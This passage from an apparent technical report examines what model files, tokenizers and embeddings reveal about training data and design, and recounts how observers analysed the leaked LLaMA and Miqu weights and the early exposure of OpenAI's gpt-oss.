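The training data also affect which pairs a model uses. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) trained a small attention network on artificial 4,096-token sequences, varying only how far information persisted through them, from 32 to 2,048 tokens. When information persisted farther, the network relied on pairs that rotated more slowly, and their speed was almost exactly inversely proportional to that distance. Two models with the same base and training length can therefore show different patterns. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) adds that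 the size of queries and keys only approximately measures how much a model uses a pair, because it doesn't show whether the queries and keys point in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues' findings suggest a way to detect sliding windows. A windowed layer in gpt-oss never compares tokens more than 127 positions apart, so training may lead it to use faster pairs than the neighbouring layers do. If so, row sizes would alternate from layer to layer. gpt-oss would be a good model to test this on because its windowed layers are publicly known.

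Some experimental models do store rotation speeds among their weights. Karypis and colleagues let training adjust the speeds, which adds 32 parameters to the whole model. In each of their six runs, one pair came to carry most of the information about position, and its wavelength was about 2.2 times the training length. An investigator who found such a pair could calculate the training length. But the 32 parameters only multiply the original speeds, so the investigator would still need to know the base.

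### Number formats

A checkpoint shows how precisely the developer stored each weight. gpt-oss keeps its expert weights in MXFP4, a format with 4 bits per weight and a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights. The average is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight, which matches the figure in OpenAI's model card. The attention matrices, the routers and the two vocabulary matrices use 16 bits per weight.

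File sizes alone are enough to check this. The 114.66 billion expert weights take up 60.9 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each, and the other 2.17 billion parameters take up 4.3 gigabytes at 16 bits each, for a total of 65.2 gigabytes. The fifteen weight files on OpenAI's download page add up to 65.3 gigabytes. If every parameter were stored at 16 bits, the model would need 234 gigabytes.

A developer can produce such a file by training the model at higher precision and rounding the weights at the end, which usually reduces quality somewhat, or by including the rounding in training so that the weights adapt to it. OpenAI used the second method at least for post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The model card states that the expert weights were in MXFP4 during post-training, but it gives no number format for the longer stage before that.

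The weights file can't show whether a developer rounded the weights only at the end of training or earlier. It contains valid MXFP4 numbers either way, and the configuration file lists the format but not when OpenAI applied it. Someone who also had a 16-bit copy from before the rounding could compare the two versions. If the rounded version were clearly worse, that would suggest the developer had rounded the weights only at the end.

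NVIDIA used 4-bit numbers much earlier in training. It pretrained the two larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra, in its own NVFP4 format, rounding the weights, the intermediate results and the gradients. In tests on smaller models, NVFP4 training increased the error by less than 1% compared with 16-bit training. NVFP4 has an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, so it averages 4.5 bits per weight. An investigator could therefore distinguish it from MXFP4 by file size.

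NVIDIA kept the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. The attention matrices stayed at 16 bits, and the output matrices of the Mamba layers used 8 bits because 4-bit rounding had turned as many as 40% of their values into zeros in the smallest model. If a leaked file had the same mixture of formats, it would be only weak evidence of low-precision training, because someone compressing a finished model would also have good reason to keep those parts at higher precision.

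A file can also store weights at a higher precision than most of the training arithmetic used. The training run for *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) did most of its matrix multiplications in 4-bit NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens but kept the weights in 16 bits. A checkpoint from that stage would look like one from ordinary 16-bit training.

The reverse case, a compressed model converted back to 16 bits, is easier to detect. People often do this so that more software can run the model, but it doesn't restore the lost precision. A file converted from MXFP4 would have at most fifteen different values in each block of 32 weights, whereas nearly all the weights in an ordinary 16-bit block would differ. Other compressed formats, including those of the leaked Miqu files, also limit the number of values in a block. The pattern would prove that someone had rounded the weights, but it wouldn't show whether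 that was the developer or a later user.

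## What do the tokenizer and the token embeddings reveal?

Before training a model, a developer builds the tokenizer from a sample of text and then keeps it fixed, so its vocabulary reflects that sample. The token embeddings are weights learned during training, so they reflect the text the model trained on. The two bodies of text can differ a great deal, and much of the confusion about what a tokenizer reveals comes from treating them as the same.

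### How byte-pair encoding records frequencies

Nearly all current models use a vocabulary built with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single bytes, which for English are single letters. It finds the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in a body of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The merge list records these merges in order.

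Suppose a text contains "the" five times, "hat" three times, and "he" and "at" once each. The merges are:

| Step | Merge | Times the pair occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 6 |
| 2 | t + he | 5 |
| 3 | a + t | 4 |
| 4 | h + at | 3 |

If a second text has "the" three times and "hat" five times, with the rest unchanged, the merge order becomes a + t, h + at, h + e, t + he. Anyone with the two merge lists could tell which text used "hat" more often.

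The merge order also limits the proportions in which the two texts could have been mixed. Let p be the first text's share of the mixture. For every ten words, "h + e" occurs 6p + 4(1 − p) times and "a + t" occurs 4p + 6(1 − p) times. If "h + e" was merged first, it was at least as frequent as "a + t", so p is at least 1/2. If "t + he" was merged second, then 5p + 3(1 − p) is at least 4p + 6(1 − p), so p is at least 3/4. If "a + t" was merged second instead, p is between 1/2 and 3/4.

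### Estimating the mixture

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this reasoning into a practical method. They collect sample text for each category of interest, such as French or Python code, and replay the target tokenizer's merges on every sample. At each step t, the pair that the tokenizer merged, m, must have been at least as frequent in the whole mixture as any other pair q:

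Σ_i α_i c_i,t(m) ≥ Σ_i α_i c_i,t(q)

Here α_i is the unknown share of category i, and c_i,t is the number of times a pair occurs in that category's sample after the earlier merges. Thousands of merges give billions of inequalities. Because the samples aren't the original training text, no set of shares satisfies them all, so a linear program is used to find the shares that violate them least.

To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers on known mixtures for each setting. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 points for random guessing. With five kinds of English-language data, such as books, Wikipedia and code, it was 1.3 points, because these sources share most of their vocabulary. For tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the error rose from 0.015 points to 1.7 when the samples came from Wikipedia instead.

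Their estimates for some commercial tokenizers, in percent, are below. Academic text and Wikipedia make up the rest.

| Tokenizer | English web | English books | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 83.6 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.3 | 6.8 | 62.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.7 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| LLaMA | 11.3 | 23.1 | 19.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude 2 | 12.7 | 17.4 | 57.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemma | 25.7 | 12.8 | 25.9 | 28.4 |

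None of this required a leak. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

The language figures fit what the developers have disclosed. OpenAI described GPT-2's data as English, and Meta listed the twenty languages that dominate the estimate for LLaMA. The book figures are less certain because they depend on telling one kind of English from another, which the method did worst at in testing, and because the samples of books and web pages may not match the developers' own.

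LLaMA also shows that a tokenizer's training data can differ greatly from the model's. Meta reported that about 82% of the model's training data came from web crawls and 4.5% from books, but the merge list suggests that the shares for the tokenizer were 11% and 23%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta used a larger share of books for the tokenizer because books have a more standard vocabulary.

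Some developers copy all or part of another model's tokenizer. The first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, so they reflect text that OpenAI chose. Only the remaining 27,744 contain information about Meta's choices, and Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48.5% of the text they were learned from was not in English. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 also took its vocabulary from the GPT-3.5 tokenizer. Copied merges can be a clue to a model's ancestry, but they are useless as evidence about the borrower's data.

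The same caution applies to gpt-oss. OpenAI states that the gpt-oss tokenizer extends o200k, GPT-4o's tokenizer, with tokens for laying out conversations. The GPT-4o row in the table therefore describes text that OpenAI had gathered for a different model by the spring of 2024. It doesn't show that 39% of gpt-oss's training text was in languages other than English.

A developer could withhold the merge list, since *Train It and Forget It* (2025) shows that a tokenizer can run without it. But Hayase and colleagues found that the list can be rebuilt if the tokens are still numbered in the order they were created.

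### Looking for particular content

Later studies have used vocabularies to look for more specific kinds of training text. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the tokens of three or more Chinese characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary, which GPT-5 and gpt-oss also use. A panel of six experts judged 773 of these tokens, or 46.6%, to be "polluted", mostly with gambling (27.7%) or adult content (13.2%). GPT-4's vocabulary had no such tokens.

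Zhang and colleagues estimated how common a string was from its token number. BPE creates frequent tokens early and so gives them low numbers. They fitted a curve relating number to frequency on public datasets, then applied it elsewhere. In mC4, a public web dataset, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while a manual check gave 2.14%. The estimate was the right order of magnitude but almost half too high.

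They estimated that pages related to one Japanese adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese data. When they mixed such pages into a public dataset at that rate and trained a tokenizer, her name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o, 185,946. This supports the estimate for the tokenizer's training data, but they present it as an estimate for the model's training data. They also write that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as the Chinese for "hello", but the two tokens have nearly the same number, so their estimated frequencies must be similar. The factor of 2.6 seems to come from a formula that also counts length, as the name has five characters and "hello" has two.

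Another approach tests whether a specific dataset, such as the text of one website, was in the tokenizer's training text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced it, and Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) improved it in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*. A rare string that the site uses constantly may become a token only because the site was included, while common strings become tokens either way and so provide no evidence. Jain and colleagues measure how much of a site's text consists of such rare tokens, then compare the result with the same measurement on tokenizers they trained without the site.

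The method was tested on 4,133 websites, half of which were in the training text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size of gpt-oss's, a site from the training text scored higher than one from outside it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside sites, the method correctly flagged 36.8% of the sites in the training text. Merge order is very useful for estimating proportions, but it was almost no help here because one site hardly changes it. The method also assumes that the investigator has similar text and knows how the developer trained the tokenizer.

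A single document can be enough to create a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to their origins using its public tokenizer data. Some long fragments of "Lorem ipsum" came from one file illustrating the maximum length of variable names in Java. A Swiss German word came from one file of solutions to a word game.

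### Tokens that training hardly touched

Land and Bartolo focused mainly on what happens when such strings are missing from the model's own training data. The vocabulary then contains tokens whose embeddings the model has barely learned. These are often called glitch tokens, because a model may respond to them with nonsense. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from the GPT-2 vocabulary.

In a model with separate input and output matrices, a token's input embedding gets a learning signal only when the token occurs in the training text. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every training step. If it applies to the embeddings, those of unseen tokens shrink towards zero; otherwise they stay at their random starting values, which are usually small. Either way, their norms (vector lengths) tend to be low.

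Models that use one matrix for both input and output embeddings need a different test. At every step, training lowers the output scores of all the tokens that didn't come next. This pushes the embeddings of tokens that never come next in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo look for embeddings that point the same way as those of known unused tokens.

In OLMo v1.7, an open model whose token counts are available, all of these measures correlated strongly with how often each token had occurred in training, and not only for the rarest tokens. When the model was prompted to repeat each of 49,575 tokens, it gave the right token a probability below 1% for 191 of them. Of those 191, 175 were among the 2% of tokens that the measure had ranked as most suspicious.

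The number of failures also indicates how well a tokenizer fits a model's data. GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo v1.7 use closely related tokenizers, built from a public dataset called the Pile. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were also trained on the Pile, and only 10 and 14 of their 993 most suspicious tokens failed. OLMo was trained on other data, and 178 failed in the main comparison. An investigator could therefore treat a high count in an unfamiliar model as a sign that its tokenizer was built from different data than the model was trained on.

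*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a particularly clear example from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with public training data. In its input matrix, 251 embeddings have shrunk almost to zero, nearly all of them to norms of about 3 × 10⁻¹². None of these tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. Every token that did occur has a norm between 0.11 and 0.60, so the two groups don't overlap.

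### The embeddings of gpt-oss

In September 2025, a month after OpenAI released gpt-oss, a researcher plotted a histogram of the norms of the model's input embeddings. About 936 tokens form a separate group with norms around 2, far below the rest. The highest norms are above 200.

Most of the low group are reserved tokens, which OpenAI left spare. It also contains 13 single bytes, 11 of which (F5 to FF in hexadecimal) never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. The last member is token 20,373, which consists of the last five of the six bytes that encode "Macau" in Chinese. It is probably a fragment left over from building the token for the full word, which is a simpler explanation than the researcher's suggestion that it mixed two Chinese encodings. BPE rarely uses the fragment once it has a token for the whole word, so the low norm doesn't mean that Macau was missing from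 gpt-oss's training data.

The researcher attributed the low norms to weight decay and proposed using them to learn about the training run. Their spread might indicate how widely the random starting values varied, and their average might indicate the number of training steps if the learning rate were known.

Readers objected that developers often exempt embeddings from weight decay. *OLMoE* (2024) calls this common, although OLMoE's developers didn't do it. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) notes that OLMo 2's official settings exempt the input matrix but not the output matrix. OpenAI's model card doesn't mention weight decay.

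The norms alone don't show how much weight decay shrank the embeddings. A norm of 2 over 2,880 numbers means each number is typically about 0.037. OpenAI initialised GPT-2 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is the same order of magnitude, so the embeddings may never have shrunk. But OpenAI trained gpt-oss in PyTorch, whose default for embeddings is a standard deviation of 1. That would give an initial norm of about 54, which weight decay would have had to reduce by a factor of 27. The spread of the group can't distinguish these cases, because weight decay shrinks the spread and the average by the same factor. The proposed calculation of the step count therefore needs more information.

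The objection is less of a problem for the claim that the model was never trained on these tokens, because they would form a separate group with or without weight decay. Another objection was that the input and output matrices might be the same, but the gpt-oss files contain two separate matrices.

### The highest norms

The English tokens with the highest norms are " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7) and "ocode" (235.1), the second half of "pseudocode". "The", "Moreover", " logic" and " thereby" are also near the top. Many of these words are common in step-by-step reasoning, especially about code. The researcher suggested that OpenAI might have finished training with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, after which all other embeddings shrank slightly, or that reasoning words might have received larger adjustments throughout training.

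The first explanation also depends on weight decay. A token's norm can reflect how often the token occurred, when in training it occurred, how varied its contexts were and how large the adjustments were at the time. Someone with only one weights file can't tell these causes apart. A copy of gpt-oss from before its reasoning training would help, but OpenAI hasn't released one.

The non-English entries on the list include words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, as well as Thai football phrases and many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, with norms of about 190 to 214. The researcher had expected rare tokens like these to have low norms and did not explain why they don't.

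In a model with separate input and output matrices, an input embedding changes only when its token occurs in training or when weight decay shrinks it. If all the embeddings started at a similar size, those with norms near 200 must have grown because their tokens occurred. These norms are good evidence that the spam phrases were in gpt-oss's training data, unless OpenAI took the embeddings from an earlier model. In that case, the phrases could have been in that model's data instead. The norms don't show how often the phrases occurred.

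### Prompting GPT-5

After inspecting the files, the researcher spent the rest of the study prompting models, and the conclusions about GPT-5 depend entirely on those prompts. GPT-5 shares gpt-oss's vocabulary, but its embeddings are secret and may be quite different. The researcher used the gpt-oss norms only to pick promising tokens out of about 200,000.

In one test, GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and produced a word that means "people" in Malayalam, an Indian language. It had apparently learned something about the token's meaning but not its spelling.

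The researcher then asked GPT-5, its two smaller versions and the two gpt-oss models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and name the language of each, giving each model four attempts per token. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, served as a control and always answered correctly. In the published results for 49 tokens, GPT-5 was right on all four attempts for 18 tokens and on none for 19. All five models usually recognised a phrase meaning roughly "watch explicit videos for free".

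The researcher concluded from this that GPT-5 and gpt-oss had trained on phrases from adult websites. A correct translation is reasonable evidence that a model encountered the token in training, since it has no other way to learn what an arbitrary number stands for. But it doesn't show that the phrases came from adult websites, because they also appear in spam on hacked sites, advertisements inserted into pirated subtitles, and content filters' blocklists.

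The researcher also inferred that the tokens the models didn't recognise were probably absent from the training data. The gpt-oss norms suggest otherwise. The larger gpt-oss model never correctly translated 26 of the 49 tokens, but those 26 were on the list because their embeddings had grown so much.

Zhang and colleagues suggest how a model could encounter a token without learning its meaning. On one news page in mC4, a gambling phrase appears 67 times among other spam at the top and bottom of the page. A model trained on such pages would learn that these phrases occur together but little about what they mean. In their tests, GPT-4o could explain 43.7% of the polluted tokens and 88.0% of normal Chinese ones.

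### The correlation with GitHub

The researcher noticed that the recognised phrases tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some of its repositories contain spam, and others list banned phrases. Across the tokens, the number of hits and the number of correct answers had a rank correlation of 0.448. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

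The correlation is moderate and imprecise. If it covers about 50 tokens, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.65. More importantly, a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too. As the researcher acknowledged, the correlation would still appear if the models had learned all of these phrases from ordinary web pages. A better test would compare how well the models recognise phrases that are common on GitHub but rare on the rest of the web, and the reverse.

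### Clusters in the output matrix

Researchers can also analyse the output matrix without prompts. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions and ranks them by strength. For each direction, the paper lists the tokens whose scores it raises most. In gpt-oss-120b, the top tokens for the strongest direction are punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". For some other directions, they are software terms, Chinese characters or numbers. Miyashita also used a related score to identify a known Chinese glitch token.

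Miyashita also infers what the models were trained on. In Google's Gemma 2, the most tightly grouped tokens contain the long s (ſ), a letter form that printers had largely abandoned by the early nineteenth century. Miyashita concludes that the training data included a large amount of old printed text, and draws a similar conclusion about Korean text from tight groups of Korean characters in a Qwen model.

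Land and Bartolo's work suggests the opposite reading. They found many under-trained tokens containing a long s in the first Gemma models, and Korean characters that almost never occur in normal text in an earlier Qwen model. Since training pushes the output embeddings of unused tokens in a similar direction, a tight group may consist of tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. The old books would then have been in the data used to build the tokenizer but mostly missing from the data used to train the model. An investigator could check this from the files alone by comparing the group's direction with the direction of the vocabulary's reserved tokens.

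## What did the LLaMA, Miqu and gpt-oss leaks disclose?

How much outsiders learn from a leak depends on what the developer has already published. Meta had described LLaMA in detail before its weights leaked, so the files added little about its design. Miqu appeared without a developer's name or any account of its training, so users had to work out what it was. OpenAI's gpt-oss became visible only a few days before OpenAI published the files.

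### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a family of four models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights under a noncommercial licence to researchers, officials and members of civil society, approving applicants case by case. On 3 March, a week after applications opened, someone posted a torrent (a link for downloading files from other users' computers) on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak and defended sharing models with researchers, but asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a copy.

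Accounts differ on what the first torrent contained. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) lists only the smallest and largest models, while *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter item, describes a link to the entire package. The difference soon stopped mattering because the torrent also included a download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. The independent researcher shawwn (2023) found this link among the partly downloaded files and used it to download the models directly from Meta's servers. Meta disabled the link within two hours of shawwn publicising it, and shawwn then posted a copy of everything elsewhere. shawwn also pointed out that Meta could probably have identified the leaker by looking up the link in its records.

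The copy of the largest model that nyanko7 posted as *LLaMA-65B* has weight files of 16.3 gigabytes each, a tokenizer file and a list of checksums, which are short codes for detecting damaged files. Each weight takes up 16 bits, so the model's 65.2 billion weights fill eight such files. The design settings are in a separate 101-byte parameter file, which TcDhl posted in *Meta-LLaMA-65B*. Meta had already published a paper on the models, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), and the table compares the paper with the leaked files.

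| Setting in the file | Value | In Meta's paper |
|---|---|---|
| dim (hidden size) | 8,192 | Same value |
| n_layers | 80 | Same value |
| n_heads | 64 | Same value |
| multiple_of | 256 | Missing, but the paper gives a rule for the feed-forward width |
| norm_eps | 0.00001 | Missing |
| vocab_size | −1 | Missing |

The "multiple_of" setting affects the width of the feed-forward block. The paper gives this width as two thirds of four times the hidden size, or about 21,845. Meta's code rounds that up to the next multiple of 256, which is 22,016. Anyone with the weights could read 22,016 from the tensor shapes without the parameter file.

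"norm_eps" is a small constant that keeps the normalisation step from dividing by zero. It is ten times smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose file nyanko7 posted in *LLaMA-7B*. A program that used the wrong value would compute nearly the same results unless a token's vector contained very small numbers. The vocabulary size of −1 is a placeholder, which the loading program replaces with the tokenizer's real size, 32,000.

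The paper also gives many training details that the files don't: the learning rate (0.0003 for the two smaller models and 0.00015 for the two larger ones); the batch size of 4 million tokens; the weight decay of 0.1; and the optimiser, AdamW, with its constants. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Training the largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 21 days on 2,048 NVIDIA A100 chips.

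Touvron and colleagues list how many times training went through each source of data. About 67% of the training text came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and 15% from C4, a cleaned-up dataset made from the same archive. Training for the largest models went through the Wikipedia text 2.45 times and the books 2.23 times on average, but covered only 64% of the GitHub code. One of the two book collections was Books3, which shawwn happened to have created. shawwn could have learned of its use from the paper but not from the parameter file.

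The leak therefore exposed the weights but hardly any design secrets. Meta lost control over who could use the model, though it had always meant to give outsiders the weights. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

Of the leaked files, the tokenizer file revealed the most about what Meta had left out of its paper. The paper names the algorithm and mentions that the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but doesn't describe the separate mixture of text used to train it, which Hayase and colleagues later estimated from the merge list.

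Early users misjudged LLaMA even though they had its weights. According to shawwn, the consensus on Twitter for several days was that LLaMA wrote badly. shawwn blamed the default settings in Meta's text-generation code. The temperature, which controls how often a program picks less likely tokens, was too high at 0.8, and nothing discouraged the model from repeating itself. After changing these settings, shawwn found the output close to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. This was one person's impression, but Meta's published test scores also put LLaMA in that range. Generation settings are not part of the weights, so a thief without the developer's recommended values could misjudge a model in the same way.

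### Miqu, January 2024

VentureBeat reported that a Hugging Face user called miqudev posted *miqu-1-70b* on or about 28 January 2024, and that an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. The upload consisted of three GGUF files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, with no 16-bit version. The file names indicate 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight. For a model with 69 billion parameters, the sizes work out to averages of 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits, because these formats also store scaling factors and keep some tensors at higher precision.

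In the description, *miqu 70b*, the uploader named no developer, parent model or training data, but said the prompt format was that of the French company Mistral AI. The uploader also told users in capital letters not to change the rotary settings, explaining that the model used a high rotary base and had been trained on texts of 32,000 tokens.

By 30 January, someone had printed the model's layer structure in *Discussion Thread*, a thread by the Hugging Face user cekal. The next table compares that structure with those of the largest models in Meta's first two LLaMA generations.

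| | Miqu | Llama 2 70B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Hidden size | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Width of keys and of values | 1,024 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward width | 28,672 | 28,672 | 22,016 |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Rotary base | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Every tensor is the same size as in Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released openly in July 2023. The narrow key and value matrices show grouped-query attention, which the first LLaMA models didn't have. The printout also labels the parts with names such as "LlamaAttention", but these are weaker evidence because they come from the software the user chose to load a converted copy, which would use the same names for any model that fitted.

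The tensor list settled an early argument about whether Miqu was a mixture of experts. In a thread on the model's page, one user guessed that it was, and that it had been fine-tuned on text from Mistral Medium, Mistral's best commercial model at the time. Another replied that it couldn't be, because the file had no router. Others suspected a "frankenmerge", a model that hobbyists assemble from the layers of several existing ones. Frankenmerges usually have more layers than the models they are built from, but Miqu has exactly as many as Llama 2 70B. The tensor list couldn't rule out every kind of merge, though, because averaging the weights of several Llama 2 models would leave all the shapes unchanged.

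The vocabulary size was weak evidence, since Mistral's own models also had 32,000 tokens, though not the same ones. Stronger evidence is that Miqu writes fluent English with the tokenizer of a small Llama 2 model, which is loaded in early instructions for running a converted copy, preserved in *miqu 1 70b sf GPTQ*. If Miqu's token numbers had stood for different strings, the output would have been gibberish.

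### Testing Miqu's rotary base

Miqu's rotary base of 1,000,000 was the one setting that didn't fit Llama 2. The user Nexesenex (2024) wrote in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* that the only other Llama 2 models they knew of with this base were CodeLlama, Meta's family of programming models. Nexesenex therefore compared Miqu with CodeLlama 70B, which Meta released just after Miqu appeared. The comparison tested 2-bit versions of both models on 81 passages of 512 tokens each, using several values of the base. The scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

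| Rotary base | Miqu | CodeLlama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.34 | 6.57 |
| 50,000 | 4.88 | 6.82 |
| 100,000 | 4.78 | 7.11 |
| 500,000 | 4.66 | 8.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.65 | 9.79 |

A thief without a configuration file would have to search by trial in this way. The test was good enough to tell the two models apart. Miqu did best with a base of 1,000,000, and running it with Llama 2's usual base would have raised its perplexity by 15%. CodeLlama 70B did best at 10,000, although users expected 1,000,000, the value used in earlier CodeLlama models. But the test couldn't identify Miqu's exact base, because the scores at 500,000 and 1,000,000 were almost the same, as expected with such short passages, and Nexesenex didn't try any base above 1,000,000.

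Longer passages gave better evidence about context length. Miqu's perplexity was 3.69 on passages of 6,144 tokens, slightly better than at Llama 2's limit of 4,096. Over the same increase in length, CodeLlama 70B's perplexity jumped from 5.6 to 154. Miqu could clearly handle more text than Llama 2, but these tests stopped far short of the 32,000 tokens in its description.

Someone must have trained the model further to make it work with the new base. In *Arch speculations*, grimulkan suspected early on that somebody had raised the base of Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it. After looking at the files, grimulkan still thought Miqu was a Llama 2 variant and saw no obvious sign of a Mistral model. The settings did contain a faint sign, since Mistral's Mixtral model of December 2023 also had a base of 1,000,000 and a context of about 32,000 tokens.

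None of this established that Miqu's weights came from Llama 2. A company could copy Llama 2's design and tokenizer and train new weights from random starting values, and those weights would have the same shapes. Comparing Miqu's weights with Meta's would have been a much better test, but grimulkan didn't attempt it because GGUF files made the comparison inconvenient.

By 30 January, the user 152334H (2024) had removed that obstacle in *added NOMERGE license* by expanding the 5-bit file to 16 bits per weight and rearranging it for PyTorch. This let people train and compare the model with ordinary tools. The conversion was error-prone, and 152334H described the tensors as "rotated less wrongly" than in somebody else's attempt. 152334H tested the conversion by giving the original and converted models the same prompt. Both texts began with the same 22 words and then diverged, so the conversion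 was at least roughly right.

### How users linked Miqu to Mistral

Users connected Miqu with Mistral mostly through evidence from outside the weights. The uploader's description named Mistral's prompt format, and the model's name also suggested a link. VentureBeat quotes Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondering whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". These clues were weak because anyone can put a prompt format in a description or choose a misleading name.

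The model's answers were better evidence. On 30 January, an X user called Teortaxes posted a comparison of Miqu with the version of Mistral Medium on Perplexity Labs, a website for trying out models. *Mistral Medium leak confirmed* (Demirkol, 2024) reproduces the post. Teortaxes accepted that a prankster could have trained a model to know the standard test puzzles, but did not believe that a prankster had also trained it to phrase its answers in Russian exactly as Mistral Medium did.

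A model trained on text from Mistral Medium would also tend to sound like it, and a user in grimulkan's thread thought Miqu's training data might come from such a collection of questions and answers. That would explain a similar style better than it explains identical wording in a language few people would have thought to include in the collection. However, Teortaxes published only a few examples and no systematic comparison.

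Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the argument on 31 January when he wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". He said Mistral had "retrained this model from Llama 2" as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could start working quickly with a few customers. The pretraining had finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B.

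Mistral 7B came out on 27 September 2023 and Llama 2 on 18 July, so the pretraining took at most ten weeks. The model was four months old when it leaked. As with LLaMA, someone who had received it legitimately seems to have leaked it. Mistral didn't ask Hugging Face to remove it. Instead, Mensch proposed an edit titled "Might consider attribution" to the model's page.

The users who had inspected the files were right about the architecture, and Mensch's statement supports their view that the model descended from Llama 2. One user in mrfakename's thread came very close, guessing that Mistral had trained an early model on the Llama architecture for a quick presentation, but to investors rather than customers.

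Much less could be inferred from the files about how much training Miqu had received. grimulkan suspected a fine-tune, which could have been a small project by an individual, whereas Mensch described a pretraining run on a company's entire cluster. Both would produce the same tensor list and rotary base. Test scores offered a hint, with the 2-bit Miqu answering 56% of 299 difficult science questions correctly, compared with 44% for a 3-bit version of Llama 2 70B that other developers had adapted to contexts of 32,000 tokens. But Miqu had also learned to follow instructions, which may account for part of the gap.

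Mensch's post doesn't give the amount or kind of training data, the learning rate, or the number of training steps, and it doesn't mention Mistral Medium. Mensch confirmed only that Miqu was an old Mistral model, although Demirkol's headline presents the post as confirmation that Mistral Medium had leaked. The Decoder reported that Miqu scored higher than Mistral Medium on some tests, which suggests that the two weren't identical, but differences in how people ran the tests could also explain the higher scores. Teortaxes' comparison makes it likely that Miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium.

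Mensch did not explain the watermark either. In the discussion under the proposed edit, *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners a quantised version in the first place, and that the leaker might have made the smaller files from the largest one. Nexesenex thought the 2-bit file came from a 16-bit original. Compressing the 5-bit file to 2 bits with the same software might settle this. An exact match with the leaked 2-bit file would show that the leaker needed only the 5-bit version, but a mismatch could just mean that the software version was different.

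### gpt-oss, August 2025

The evidence about the gpt-oss exposure is much thinner. On 1 August 2025, the X user main_horse posted about an OpenAI model on Hugging Face. A discussion of the post on the technology forum Hacker News was titled "OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face". Some commenters thought the exposure was an accident, and others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

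OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), includes an example in which a user tells gpt-oss-120b that details about it have leaked in the past couple of days and asks how many experts it has in each layer. The model searches the web 28 times and finds an article that describes the larger gpt-oss model as having 36 layers, 128 experts and 4 active experts. All three numbers match the official specifications in the announcement.

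The tensor list doesn't show the number of active experts, so the article's source had probably seen a configuration file or some other description of the model, or had guessed from similar models. OpenAI had worked with about a dozen companies before the launch, including Hugging Face and Ollama, so people outside OpenAI already needed to know how to run the model.

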